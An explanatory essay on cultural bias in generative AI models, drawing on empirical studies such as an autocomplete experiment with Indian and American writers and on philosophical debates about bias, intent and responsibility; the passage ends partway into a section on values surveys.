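# Cultural bias in generative models that have no intent, and who is responsible for it

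## What bias, intent and responsibility mean, and how a generative model is built

Cultural bias in generative models is a systematic tendency to favour, centre or misrepresent some cultures, nations, languages or ethnic groups. A generative model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of text or images to produce new text or images of a similar kind. Chatbots, autocomplete tools and image generators all run on such models. Researchers have documented this bias many times, most often in favour of the West and above all the United States. Its moral and legal significance is less settled, because many people hold that a model has no beliefs and no intent, meaning no aim that it acts to achieve.

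In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people from India and 58 from the United States to write short pieces in English, including one about a favourite festival. Some wrote unaided. The others had autocomplete from GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, which suggested the next few words whenever they paused; they could accept a suggestion by pressing Tab. When Indian participants started writing about their favourite festival, the first suggestion was always Christmas. According to the summary in *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), AI help raised the measured similarity of Indian to American writing from 0.48 to 0.54, while American writing hardly moved towards Indian.

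Calling GPT-4o biased may describe the model itself, or it may be shorthand for the text it learned from and the people who made it. Responsibility for the suggestion could fall on several parties. OpenAI trained the model. The researchers wrote the instruction that made it work as an autocomplete tool, and they revised the wording until the suggestions satisfied them. The participants pressed Tab to accept it.

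### What people mean by "bias"

*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) defines bias, in its most neutral sense, as any systematic deviation from a norm or standard. Its running example is a university that trains a model on past students' records to predict who will succeed. The model has a statistical bias if its predictions deviate systematically from the records, and a moral bias if they depend illegitimately on a student's gender. A model can have either without the other. If racism at the university held minority students back for years, a model that faithfully reproduces the records has no statistical bias, but it will unfairly rate new minority students as less likely to succeed. Correcting for the racism would make the model fairer but statistically biased relative to the records.

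Engineers also use "bias" in a neutral sense. A learning procedure needs assumptions to make predictions about new examples from a finite set of old ones, and these assumptions are its inductive bias. *The Technology of Outrage* (Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord, 2024) describes a program that can only fit straight lines of the form y = Ax + B. If the true relationship is the curve y = x², the program will predict badly however much data it gets. Designers often build in such assumptions deliberately, to steer the learning away from hopeless solutions.

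In everyday use, bias means unfair treatment. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a report on a 1995 workshop, defines a biased technology as one that discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. The definition does not mention intent. It excludes systematic errors that have no unfair outcome and unfair outcomes that happen only once.

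Bridewell and colleagues describe an argument that reaches an absurd conclusion because it confuses these meanings. Many AI researchers accept that people are algorithms. Some also insist that algorithms cannot be biased, since a mathematical formula contains no information about race or gender. Together, these claims imply that people cannot be biased. But the claim that algorithms cannot be biased is plausible for a learning procedure that has not yet received any data, and when "bias" means social prejudice. The people we accuse of prejudice have had years of experience to learn from. If the terms are used consistently, the argument supports only the conclusion that people have no social prejudice before they have experienced anything. Even that assumes that humans are born without any tendency to sort one another into groups, which the evidence leaves open.

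People can easily make the same mistake with generative models. Since every learning procedure has an inductive bias, someone may conclude that bias is unavoidable and that a complaint about Christmas misses the point. Someone else may find that a model's output departs from world population figures and call this an injustice, without any argument about who has lost what. Philosophers disagree about whether something without beliefs can be biased in the pejorative sense.

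### Where bias comes from

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three kinds according to its origin, and researchers still use their division. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes that predate the technology. It can enter a design without anyone's knowledge and despite good intentions. A workshop report by Friedman and colleagues cites a finding that designers of educational software sometimes unknowingly made it suit boys better than girls. Technical bias comes from the way designers solve technical problems, for instance when they reduce a human quality that varies by degree to a yes or no. Emergent bias appears only in use, often because the users differ from those the designers had in mind. For example, American educational software of the time often rewarded competitive play, which put pupils from cultures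 that prize cooperation at a disadvantage.

The Christmas suggestion could belong under any of these headings. English-language text may contain more about Christmas than about Diwali, which would be preexisting bias. An autocomplete tool shows one continuation at a time, so a slight lead for Christmas in the model's probabilities can put it first for every writer, which would be technical bias. A tool that suits Americans well enough may also become biased when a company offers it in India, which would be emergent bias. These categories date from a time when people wrote software line by line. In a model that learns its behaviour from data, preexisting and technical bias are much harder to tell apart, and doing so takes experiments.

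### Why cultural bias needs a stated standard

If bias is deviation from a standard, a charge of cultural bias is unclear until someone names the standard. Standards in use include the make-up of the world's population, the answers that people in a country give to surveys, and equal treatment of groups. These often conflict. The Christmas suggestion is plainly skewed when measured against the population of India, most of whom are Hindu, but a tool that offered Christmas to every writer would, in a narrow sense, treat them all equally.

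Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, account for the disagreement by setting a different ideal score for each kind of sentence. They take pairs of items, one local and one Western, such as the Korean drink sikhye and espresso, and compute how likely a language model is to continue a sentence with each, correcting for how common the item is in general. Their score is the percentage of pairs in which the Western item is more likely. When the sentence names a culture ("A representative Korean dessert drink"), the ideal score is 0. When it gives no hint ("Alone at home, drinking"), the ideal is 50, an even split. In Korean, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4 on sentences without a hint, which is almost perfect, but 47.0 on sentences that named the culture, so the hint had barely any effect. In Vietnamese, it scored 19.7 without a hint and 12.8 with the culture named. The second score is fairly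 close to the ideal of 0, but the first is far from an even split because the model favoured Vietnamese items. Which language looks fairer therefore depends on which of the two scores is reported.

Comparing models' answers with the world's population also gives mixed results. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, asked models to guess a user's country without any clues. Most answers were refusals, but the country named most often was the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. One version of Qwen, a Chinese model, named it 94% of the time. But when asked for a temperature or a distance, again without clues about the user, the models answered mostly in metric units, which most of the world uses but most Americans don't.

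A model's measured cultural values depend on the survey used to measure them. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi–Chinese developers all fell in the same half of a standard map of cultural values. It attributes the "Western bias" that others had found less to training data than to the test used, which was ten questions in English.

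Misrepresentation is even harder to measure because it can occur without favouring any group. *Which India Survives Translation?* describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers in which a model wrote 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which someone reconnects with a small community and settles a mild conflict. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) similarly found recognisable cultural symbols inserted into a template that stays the same from country to country. In most of the countries where those symbols included stereotypes, annotators on average did not rate the stereotypes as offensive. Misrepresentation would have to be measured against how people in each country tell their own stories, which nobody has quantified.

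### How developers build a generative model, and who decides what

To build a generative model, a dataset curator first collects text or images, mostly from the web. The curator may be a university group, a non-profit or the developer, which is the organisation that trains and releases the model. The choice of sources determines whose work the model will learn from. Curators and developers then remove duplicates, spam and material they consider harmful, often using a list of forbidden words. Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that such lists remove a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, including the words that LGBTQI+ communities use to discuss sexual health. Labelling can add further stereotypes. Data bias is a skew in whose work the data includes or lacks, and in how people have labelled it.

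In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the fragment that actually came next becomes more probable. The procedure repeats this many times across the data. Image generators learn in a similar way from captioned pictures. The developer chooses the model's design, how often to train on each source and what counts as an error. If every error counts the same, a model can do well overall by being accurate about the majority, even if it is often wrong about everyone else. Pretraining alone produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions.

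Post-training turns the base model into something like an assistant. Employees and contractors write model answers and rate the model's attempts, increasingly with help from other models, and the developer trains on the results. The developer decides most directly at this stage how the model should behave, because it writes the guidelines and chooses the raters. Model bias is any skew in the finished model's behaviour, including skew that the data alone do not explain. For example, Miao and colleagues searched large collections of web text and found metric and imperial units of size about equally often, and imperial units of speed in roughly 70% of cases. A model that merely copied those frequencies would not lean so heavily towards the metric system. Birhane treats "bias in, bias out", the slogan that data alone cause bias, as a myth.

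The deployer, the organisation that uses a model in a product or a decision, usually adds instructions that the user never sees and often filters what goes in and comes out. A company such as OpenAI is both developer and deployer of its own chatbot. Some image generators rewrite the user's request before the image model receives it, and *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) found that this rewriting treats the United States as the closest thing to an unmarked default. The deployer also decides who will use the product and for what. Fazelpour and Danks point out that identical code can be unbiased at one university and biased at another. System bias is a skew in the deployed product as a whole, which includes the model and any added instructions, filters and rewriting.

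The Christmas suggestion is evidence only of system bias. To trace it to GPT-4o itself, someone would have to run the model under different instructions and see whether Christmas still came first. Tracing it to the data would require access to the data, which OpenAI has not published.

### Kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility is only about who or what brought about an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion she had no reason to expect. It may be wrong to blame her, even though she caused it. A model can be causally responsible in the same way as an object such as a loose roof tile. To blame someone is to treat the outcome as a wrong and hold it against them, which presupposes capacities that most people think normal adults have and animals and very young children lack.

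A person or company is answerable for an outcome if others can rightly ask them to explain and justify it. Philosophers use "answerability" in several ways, and this one is close to what Nissenbaum called accountability. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) reports that she wanted someone to answer for malfunctions that kill people and also for those that make people lose time, convenience or contentment. An unwanted Christmas in a model's output is one of these smaller harms, and a company can owe an explanation for it without deserving blame.

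Legal liability depends on the consequences that a statute or a court attaches to the outcome, such as damages or a fine. A company can be liable even if it did nothing wrong, as under many countries' rules on defective products, and plenty of blameworthy conduct is lawful. The duty to repair concerns who must put things right and keep them from happening again. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn argued that his profession thinks too much about escaping blame and too little about this "positive" responsibility to minimise harm. The extent of the duty is open to dispute, since a phone maker can hardly be responsible for every use of a phone, including as part of a roadside bomb.

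Philosophers usually require control and knowledge for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a button on the wall of a gym and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. Most philosophers think he loses that excuse if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he ignored a clear warning sign above the button. Neither the control condition nor the knowledge condition requires that he meant to hurt her.

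People disagree about how much John must have foreseen, and the answer matters for AI developers. On a strict view he must have realised that Mary might break her arm, while on a looser one he need only have realised that somebody might get hurt. By 2024 researchers had published a good deal on the Western lean of language models, so a developer could hardly claim not to have foreseen it, though it could honestly say that nobody foresaw Christmas turning up in an Indian's essay. The looser view seems the better fit for a product that millions of people use in ways nobody can list beforehand. Some philosophers go much further than the strict view and hold that careless ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew to be wrong. That would excuse most careless people, and critics object that it would excuse a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy.

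Control is the harder condition to meet when many people share the work. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and slow follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the investigators Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame any one person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. In a responsibility gap, which is a more radical problem, it seems that someone should be blamed for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such gaps would grow as people lost direct control over what computers do. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed holding the machines themselves accountable, though not responsible, roughly as we correct a dog. Deborah Johnson objected that this draws attention away from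 the people who design and deploy the machines. Her objection is strong for generative models, since a developer has to decide to retrain one.

In the autocomplete experiment, there is no responsibility gap on the deployers' side. The researchers controlled the instruction, expected a Western lean, and recruited Indian writers to find out what effect it would have. They have a good defence, which is that the participants had agreed to take part in a study. OpenAI's responsibility is harder to judge. It controlled the training but not each suggestion, and nobody outside the company can say which of its choices, if any, made Christmas the first suggestion.

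## Three rejected applications: can something without beliefs be biased?

*Varieties of Bias* (Gabbrielle Johnson, 2024) uses a simpler, hypothetical example than GPT-4o to ask whether something without a mind can be biased. A woman called Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics, and all three reject her. The evaluator at the first is Mr. T, a traditionalist who has written a series of books arguing that women are naturally worse than men at abstract, logical thinking. The evaluator at the second is Ms. O, who professes equality but finds that Mary just seems less suitable. Ms. O does not spell out her reasons, and they would not hold up under questioning if she did. The third programme leaves the decision to MatGPT, software that has learned from past admissions data which students went on to successful careers in mathematics.

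In all three cases, the fact that Mary is a woman leads to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. If MatGPT's rejection is bias in the same sense as Mr. T's, then something that believes nothing can literally be biased. If not, people who call MatGPT biased must mean that its data or its makers are. Despite its name, MatGPT only issues verdicts and does not write anything. *Cognition and the Structure of Bias*, a dissertation, contains an early version of the example in which the program is called Hal.

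### Bias as a kind of belief

Johnson describes a traditional approach that treats Mr. T as the typical case. On this approach, being biased against a group means holding a belief about it, or something like a belief, such as a stereotype or prejudice. The simplest way to find out whether people are biased is then to ask them. Mr. T would readily confirm that he is. Ms. O would deny it, so a defender of this view has to credit her with a belief she doesn't know she has. Many theories of implicit bias do something similar by placing the stereotype in a part of the mind that introspection cannot reach.

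That move does not work for MatGPT. Johnson's earlier article *Algorithmic Bias* (2020) explains why with a simple learning program. An engineer wants to predict who is good with computers, so she gives the program a list of people's ages, each labelled "good" or "bad". For each new person, the program finds the five people on the list who are closest in age and assigns the label that most of them have. If most of the older people on the list are labelled "bad", the program will label a new 70-year-old "bad" too. Yet its code contains no statement about old people, only a list, a measure of distance and a rule for counting labels. A version of MatGPT that compared Mary with past students would likewise contain no statement about women's talent for mathematics.

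On the belief view, then, MatGPT has no bias, and any bias must belong to people. This view has some merit. Mr. T holds Mary's sex against her, and she can resent him for it in a way she couldn't sensibly resent a list of past students. She could also argue with him or send him evidence.

There may be no such person behind MatGPT. Johnson gives three ways the list in the computer example could have become skewed. The engineer might have found her examples in a library on the afternoon when teenagers were teaching social media to residents of a care home. She might have been prejudiced and labelled older people "bad" when they weren't. Or she might have sampled carefully and recorded a real difference, which exists because society has treated older people badly. Only the prejudiced engineer holds the belief that the theory requires. In the other two cases, a defender of the belief view finds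 no bias among the people who built the program, although the program turns down the same applicants. A program that counts votes is very unlikely to have beliefs of its own, even if language models have beliefs of a kind, as some philosophers think.

### Bias as whatever settles an open question

Johnson and Louise Antony define bias by what it does. Their account starts from a problem that philosophers call underdetermination. Any finite body of evidence is consistent with more than one conclusion, and usually with infinitely many, so anyone who draws a conclusion must be relying on something besides the evidence. On the functional account, this is a bias. Johnson defines it roughly as an assumption that does not come from the evidence and that systematically reduces the possible conclusions to a manageable number.

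Johnson's main example comes from vision. A textbook picture shows two shaded circles on a flat page, and most people see the left one as a bump and the right one as a dent. The eye receives only a flat pattern of light and dark, which would also fit the reverse, or two flat circles with shading printed on them. People see the left circle as the bump because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. That assumption was nearly always true where human vision evolved, but it produces an illusion on the printed page, where both circles are flat. Johnson adds that if we were deep-sea creatures whose light came from cracks in the sea floor, we would probably make the opposite assumption and see the bump and dent reversed.

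People cannot discover this assumption by examining their own thoughts, so vision scientists had to find it by experiment. It is not a mistake, because without some such assumption nobody would see depth. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, argues that the same holds for knowledge in general. Children master the grammar of a language by about the age of four, though the speech they hear is compatible with many different grammars, so they must bring something of their own to the task. Another example is the inductive bias that engineers build into learning programs, which Johnson considers the closest forerunner of her theory.

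On this account, social bias takes information about someone's group and produces a best guess about their traits. Mary's application does not settle whether she will succeed as a mathematician, so each of the three guesses. Mr. T relies on a belief, and Ms. O on an automatic association between women and being bad at mathematics. MatGPT relies on a measure of similarity, applied to records in which most of the successful students are men. It is impossible to tell from the records alone whether women did badly or universities seldom admitted them. All three are biased because they go from "woman" to "unsuitable", regardless of the mechanism they use.

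Johnson borrows an example from Daniel Dennett to explain how a pattern can be real without being written down anywhere. A chess player may think consciously about each move and still be surprised when an opponent complains that the player always brings the queen out early. The player never adopted a rule about the queen, but the opponent is right and can use the pattern to win.

The account also explains why bias is hard to get rid of. Johnson considers the assumption that men are dangerous. Someone's thinking may rest on the idea that men share a dangerous essence, which one could try to argue them out of. Their perception may also link men with danger statistically after years of films and news reports, and the remedy for that would be exposure to counterexamples. Correcting one bias can leave the other intact. Similarly, MatGPT would not change if a university persuaded Mr. T to retire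 or change his mind.

The weakness of the functional account is its breadth. If every conclusion that goes beyond the evidence involves a bias, a perfectly fair admissions program is biased too, and calling MatGPT biased is no criticism. Johnson accepts this and says that a further theory must separate good biases from bad ones. Antony proposes that bad biases are ordinary ones operating in bad surroundings. People are quick to generalise about danger, so they readily agree that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only a tiny fraction do. This habit is useful with ticks but does great harm when people apply it to Muslims after a terrorist attack.

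Her remedy is to change the surroundings through democracy and distributive justice, which will not help an admissions office that has to decide about Mary this spring. Antony's remarks about coins are more useful. A bent coin is biased, but a stage magician does nothing wrong by using one. It is wrong to bring it into a betting game where the other players assume it is fair. A university does much the same thing when it lets MatGPT decide while applicants assume they are getting a fair reading.

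Johnson would extend the word "bias" to a fourth evaluator, Dr. R, who looks only at standardised test scores and avoids any information about gender. Dr. R rejects Mary because she has done poorly on the tests. If women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, Johnson thinks one could argue that Dr. R's method is biased against women, since the scores serve as a proxy for gender. Many people would reply that Dr. R is an impartial judge in an unfair society. Choosing between these descriptions requires a view about what an evaluator owes applicants, which the functional account deliberately omits.

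### Bias as departure from a norm

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, makes such a view central to his 2022 book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*. On his norm-theoretic account, bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. "Systematic" rules out random error, so a referee who calls fouls haphazardly is incompetent rather than biased, unlike one who calls more of them against one team. "Genuine" means that the norm is binding whatever the person who breaks it may think. Mr. T still breaks the norm if he ignores Mary's excellent grades, even though he believes that he is judging women correctly.

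Johnson says the account explains why accusations of bias so often have no effect. People judge conduct by norms they already accept, so they find nothing wrong with their own and see departures everywhere in other people's. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. With cultural bias, someone who takes Christmas to be the obvious example of a festival will see nothing odd in a tool that suggests it.

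Mr. T and Ms. O are easy cases for Kelly, since both fail to judge Mary on the evidence and Mr. T also fails to respect her. MatGPT cannot respect or disrespect anyone. It can still depart from the norm of following the evidence, for example if it passes over exceptional grades because few past students with those grades were women. But suppose its predictions are accurate, and women who enter mathematics do drop out more often because their departments treat them badly. On Kelly's account, MatGPT would then be biased only if there is a genuine moral norm against passing that treatment on to the next generation of applicants. Fazelpour and Danks's university model had the same problem. Kelly's account does not settle whether such a norm exists.

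Critics have found departures from norms that do not look like bias. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines a basketball referee who misunderstands a rule and always penalises the attacker for a collision that the defender caused, whichever team is attacking. The error is systematic, so on Kelly's account it should be bias, but the reviewer thinks most of us would call the referee incompetent. Kelly discusses similar cases, such as people who always mispronounce a word or make the same mistake in long division. He defends his account as an "explication", a sharpened concept that captures what is important about a word and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins, but the reviewer does not think these cases are marginal.

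This disagreement affects what counts as cultural bias. The reviewer also recalls a Green Bay Packers player who said that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated everyone the same, like dogs. If bias requires favouring someone, Lombardi was unbiased, and so is a model that gives every country the same bland story with different local details. Kelly's broader definition can count such a model as biased, provided that there is a genuine norm of representing people accurately. It better fits misrepresentation, a large part of what people complain about in these models.

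### The exchange between Johnson and Kelly

Johnson and Kelly debated their theories in a 2025 symposium on Kelly's book in *Philosophical Studies*. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson raises two problems for the norm-theoretic account. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a norm without being biased, and the visual system's assumption about light is a bias but seems to violate no norm. Kelly's reply, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), argues that many typical cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination.

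Johnson had already discussed an objection of this kind, which she credits to Kelly. People with confirmation bias look for support for what they already think. They often disregard clear evidence against their view, so there is no open question for the bias to settle. Johnson suggests that even these habits probably evolved from capacities for dealing with open questions, though she concedes that it is hard to say which questions those were.

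Kelly seems to be right about Mr. T. If Mary's grades are outstanding, the evidence leaves little doubt, and he is overriding it. MatGPT fits Johnson's account better. Her appeal to evolution also has a clear counterpart in software, because engineers choose a learning procedure for its ability to generalise from a limited number of examples. MatGPT's procedure has that function even when it gets an easy case wrong.

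Kelly and Johnson also agree more than their exchange suggests. Kelly thinks that good and bad biases both violate a presumed rule of symmetry, that one should treat like cases alike, but he does not think the rule always holds. In an old philosophical story, a donkey stands between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The donkey should break the symmetry and choose one, and if it always went left, one could call that a bias. Johnson points out that two identical bales are another open question. The autocomplete tool in the experiment with Indian and American writers also had to choose, since it could show only one suggestion at a time. But Christmas and Diwali were not equal options for an Indian writer, and the tool still suggested Christmas first.

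On the question that matters most for MatGPT, they do not disagree. Neither Johnson nor Kelly requires whatever is biased to have beliefs.

### Objections to calling machines biased

People who object to calling machines biased are usually worried about responsibility. Carissa Véliz gives a philosophical version of this worry in *Moral Zombies* (2021). In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie behaves as a moral agent would but feels nothing, and Véliz argues that algorithms are much like it. She argues that understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is. In her view, an algorithm feels nothing, so its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. Because it cannot value anything, it cannot act for moral reasons, and so it can be neither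 autonomous nor accountable.

If bias were a moral failing of whatever has it, this argument would show that MatGPT cannot be biased. One can question the step from experience to understanding. A person born unable to feel physical pain can presumably grasp that it is wrong to break someone's arm, though unlike an algorithm, such a person has suffered in other ways. But MatGPT can be biased even if the argument is sound, because its conclusion is about accountability, and a bent coin is biased without being accountable.

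A more practical objection is that talk of biased machines hides the people responsible. Deborah Johnson made this point about holding computers accountable, and many AI researchers make a version of it when they insist that the fault is in the data. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022), named after a slogan of British students protesting against computer-assigned grades, recounts a well-known quarrel from 2020 about a tool for sharpening blurred photographs. The tool had turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that the system had learned from pictures of mostly white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Others go further and say that calling an algorithm biased is a category mistake, because algorithms are mathematics.

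Stinson argues that people confuse the question of where in a system bias arises with the question of who is responsible for it. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese Canadian, started two weeks late. The data was accurate, but the boards had used alphabetical order to ration something scarce. At an exam Stinson once supervised, the same rule had put about 80 students with Z surnames in one hall, all but one of them Asian. This did them no harm because they had the same desks and lighting as everyone else.

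Saying that the bias was in the sorting rule identifies the decision the school boards have to explain, so it does not excuse them. Stinson finds it hard to say whether they were negligent, because the harm was perhaps foreseeable but nobody foresaw it. The worry about hiding people is still fair for press releases, where a company can say "the algorithm was biased" and leave out who chose it. But blaming the data can equally leave out who chose the photographs.

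The remaining objection is political. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for members of an ethnic minority. The gap disappears once one accounts for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority does worse on all of these because of discrimination at school, at work and in housing. Some people will say the algorithm is unbiased because it correctly predicts who will repay, while others will say it is biased because it turns old injustices into new ones.

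According to the paper, a public charge of bias is a demand that someone repair the algorithm, compensate its victims or restrict its use. When people make such demands through laws, official guidelines or campaigns, they are trying to make others comply. The paper holds that this is authoritarian if others could reasonably disagree. Disagreement counts as reasonable only if both sides are well informed and morally serious, and the dispute would persist even if neither made a mistake in reasoning. The usual accounts of algorithmic bias assume that justice requires some form of equality and that it is wrong to contribute to an unjust situation. The paper argues that people can reasonably reject both assumptions. It therefore proposes calling an algorithm biased only if one can publicly justify the claim that using it wrongfully causes or worsens unjust inequalities. Defining bias descriptively,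 for example as lower accuracy for some groups, would not solve the problem, because listeners would still hear an accusation.

The objection implies that, where reasonable moral theories conflict, the least demanding one wins. In practice this favours the bank. It protects the bank from having a contested view of justice imposed on it, but gives no similar protection to the rejected applicants, who have to live with the contested view that a lender may take their circumstances as it finds them. For cultural bias, the objection has some force against the claim that every culture is owed an equal share of a model's output. It has very little against the complaint that a company sells Indians a writing tool that predicts the wrong festival, because even someone who isn't an egalitarian can think that a product should suit the people who pay for it.

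### Biased without being to blame

These replies all depend on the middle position that a model can be biased without being blameworthy. The case of Ms. O suggests that bias and blame are separate questions even for people. She is clearly biased against women, but whether she deserves blame depends on facts such as whether anyone had warned her about her record or she had ever checked it. If we can establish that a person is biased before deciding whether to blame them, there is no obvious reason to decide blame first for a program.

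Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of "bias", which applies to unfair referees, from an innocuous one, which applies to coins and dice. A critic might argue that if MatGPT is biased only as a coin is, Mary has no complaint about it, and that if it is biased as a referee is, we seem to be criticising it as a moral agent after all. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, makes the problem worse by doubting that "bias" has an innocuous sense at all. In his reply, Kelly refused to treat every neutral use of the word as a mistake.

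The middle position does not depend on how that dispute is resolved. Laws and admissions policies can also be biased, and that is a serious criticism of them. People campaign against a biased law and repeal it without blaming the law itself. If they blame anyone, they blame the legislators, who may be long dead. MatGPT is much more like an admissions policy than like a coin or a referee.

Calling the model biased is useful even if only people can answer for it, because the bias can outlast their involvement. Everyone who built MatGPT could resign, and it would go on rejecting women. If another university bought it, that university would have the same problem, even if its own staff had never made a biased admissions decision. A stable tendency to respond in a certain way is a disposition. Knowing about it tells people what the program will do next and what somebody has to change, which a description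 of its makers' attitudes would not.

The middle position needs a qualification, as Stinson's examples show. Alphabetical order is harmless in an exam hall but unfair when classes are short of teachers. A claim that a model is biased must therefore specify the task and the standard. If GPT-4o tends to mention Christmas first, that would be a defect in a tool for Indian writers but not in one for greetings cards in Ohio.

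### Should "positionality" replace "bias"?

MatGPT makes decisions, and the standards for decisions are fairly familiar, but much of what chatbots do is write. In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) argue that "bias" is the wrong word for language models. They point out that bias is always relative to some standard, even if the standard is unstated. In lending or hiring, the standard is a law, a benchmark or a list of protected characteristics. When a model writes a story, there is no decision to audit and no alternative output to compare the story with. Neutrality is not even desirable, since readers value writing partly for its voice.

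Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a survey by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI and language models did not establish a working definition. They also discuss social media companies that require users to register under their real names. There is no universal standard for what a real name is, so a company with such a rule has taken a position on the matter. They think critics should argue with that position rather than ask whether the system is biased in recognising names from some cultures more readily than others.

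Murray-Rust and colleagues propose the term "positionality", which comes from feminist philosophy of knowledge. It refers to the place from which someone knows and speaks, including their background, values and relation to the subject. Social scientists often publish a statement of their own position with their findings so that readers can take it into account. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that AI companies present their models as speaking from nowhere in particular. Neuman has suggested that models speak from everywhere, because they contain so many people's perspectives. Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that a model always speaks from somewhere, because a particular company chose particular texts and raters.

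That "somewhere" builds up in layers, from the texts people have written, through the selection of training data, post-training, hidden instructions and application design, to the conversation itself. For each layer, the paper separates who made it, what they intended and what the result does in practice. For example, a company's product staff write the hidden instructions. They may intend a certain personality and certain values, and they usually tell the model to keep the instructions secret. Outsiders have to test the model to find out whether it behaves as intended.

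Murray-Rust and colleagues do not claim that models are people, and they accept that a model has only read about the world and that nobody can hold it to what it says. They worry that users respond as if someone were speaking, and believe the model more than they should. They also address the objection that feminist thinkers developed positionality to explain why people disbelieved marginalised groups, including Black women, and that it is wrong to apply it to corporate machinery. They reply that the same idea can expose the opposite problem, a speaker with too much credibility.

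Naming a standard answers much of this case. The "relative to" is missing only because careless writers leave it out. Lee and colleagues state an ideal score for each kind of sentence, so readers can see what they mean by bias and dispute it. Researchers can also make comparisons in open-ended writing by changing the nationality in a request and holding everything else constant, as Rettberg and Wigers did. It may be impossible to say what a single story should have been like, but researchers who have thousands of stories can ask why nearly all of them have the same plot.

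A named standard must also be a good one, or in Kelly's terms a genuine norm, and on this point the objection still partly holds. It is easy to measure how far a model departs from an even split between sikhye and espresso, but much harder to explain who would be wronged by a different ratio. There is no agreed standard for how a culture ought to appear in fiction, and members of that culture may well disagree among themselves.

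Positionality faces this difficulty too. In what Antony calls the Bias Paradox, feminist critics argued that all knowledge is partial and that impartiality is a bad ideal, which left them without an obvious reason to object to men's partiality. If every model's output reflects some outlook, we likewise need a further reason to call an American outlook worse than any other. Murray-Rust and colleagues object that companies disguise the outlook as neutral and that users trust it too much. But this objection also relies on a standard, that people should trust a source only as much as it deserves. A company could meet that standard by announcing that its model writes from an American point of view, even if the model kept suggesting Christmas to people in India.

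The proposal is more helpful for working out who is responsible. A bias score measures the size of a skew but does not identify who produced it, whereas a table of each layer's makers and their intentions shows whom to question. The table is useful for this even if it does not replace the word "bias". For the festival essays, what Indians write about unaided is a reasonable standard, and GPT-4o's first suggestion can be biased by that standard whatever anyone intended. When a model writes a short story set in Kerala, there may be no such standard, and it makes more sense to ask whose idea of Kerala the story reflects.

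## Values surveys answered by language models: does a model hold what it expresses?

Opinions can be compared against an agreed standard, although there may be none for a story set in Kerala. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in more than 90 countries the same multiple-choice questions about religion, family and politics. Researchers can ask a language model those questions and see whose answers its own most resemble. Saying that a model holds a Finn's values because it answers like a Finn goes further than calling it biased, since bias requires no belief on Johnson's and Kelly's accounts.

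### Measuring the distance between a model and a country

Suppose a survey asks five people in an imaginary country how important God is in their lives, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very), and they answer 1, 4, 10, 10 and 10. Their average is 7. A model that is asked the same question five times and answers 7 each time matches the average but none of the individual answers.

The Wasserstein distance captures this difference. It is the smallest average number of points the model's answers would have to move to match the people's. Here one of the 7s has to move down 6 points to become a 1, and the other four have to move 3 points each, for a total of 18 points, or 3.6 per answer. The largest possible distance on this scale is 9, so researchers divide by 9 and get 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

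The best-known early result comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024), which used the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map of the world's cultures. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and concern for the environment. Tao and colleagues told five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to answer as "an average human being", then measured the straight-line distance on the map from each model to each of 107 countries and territories.

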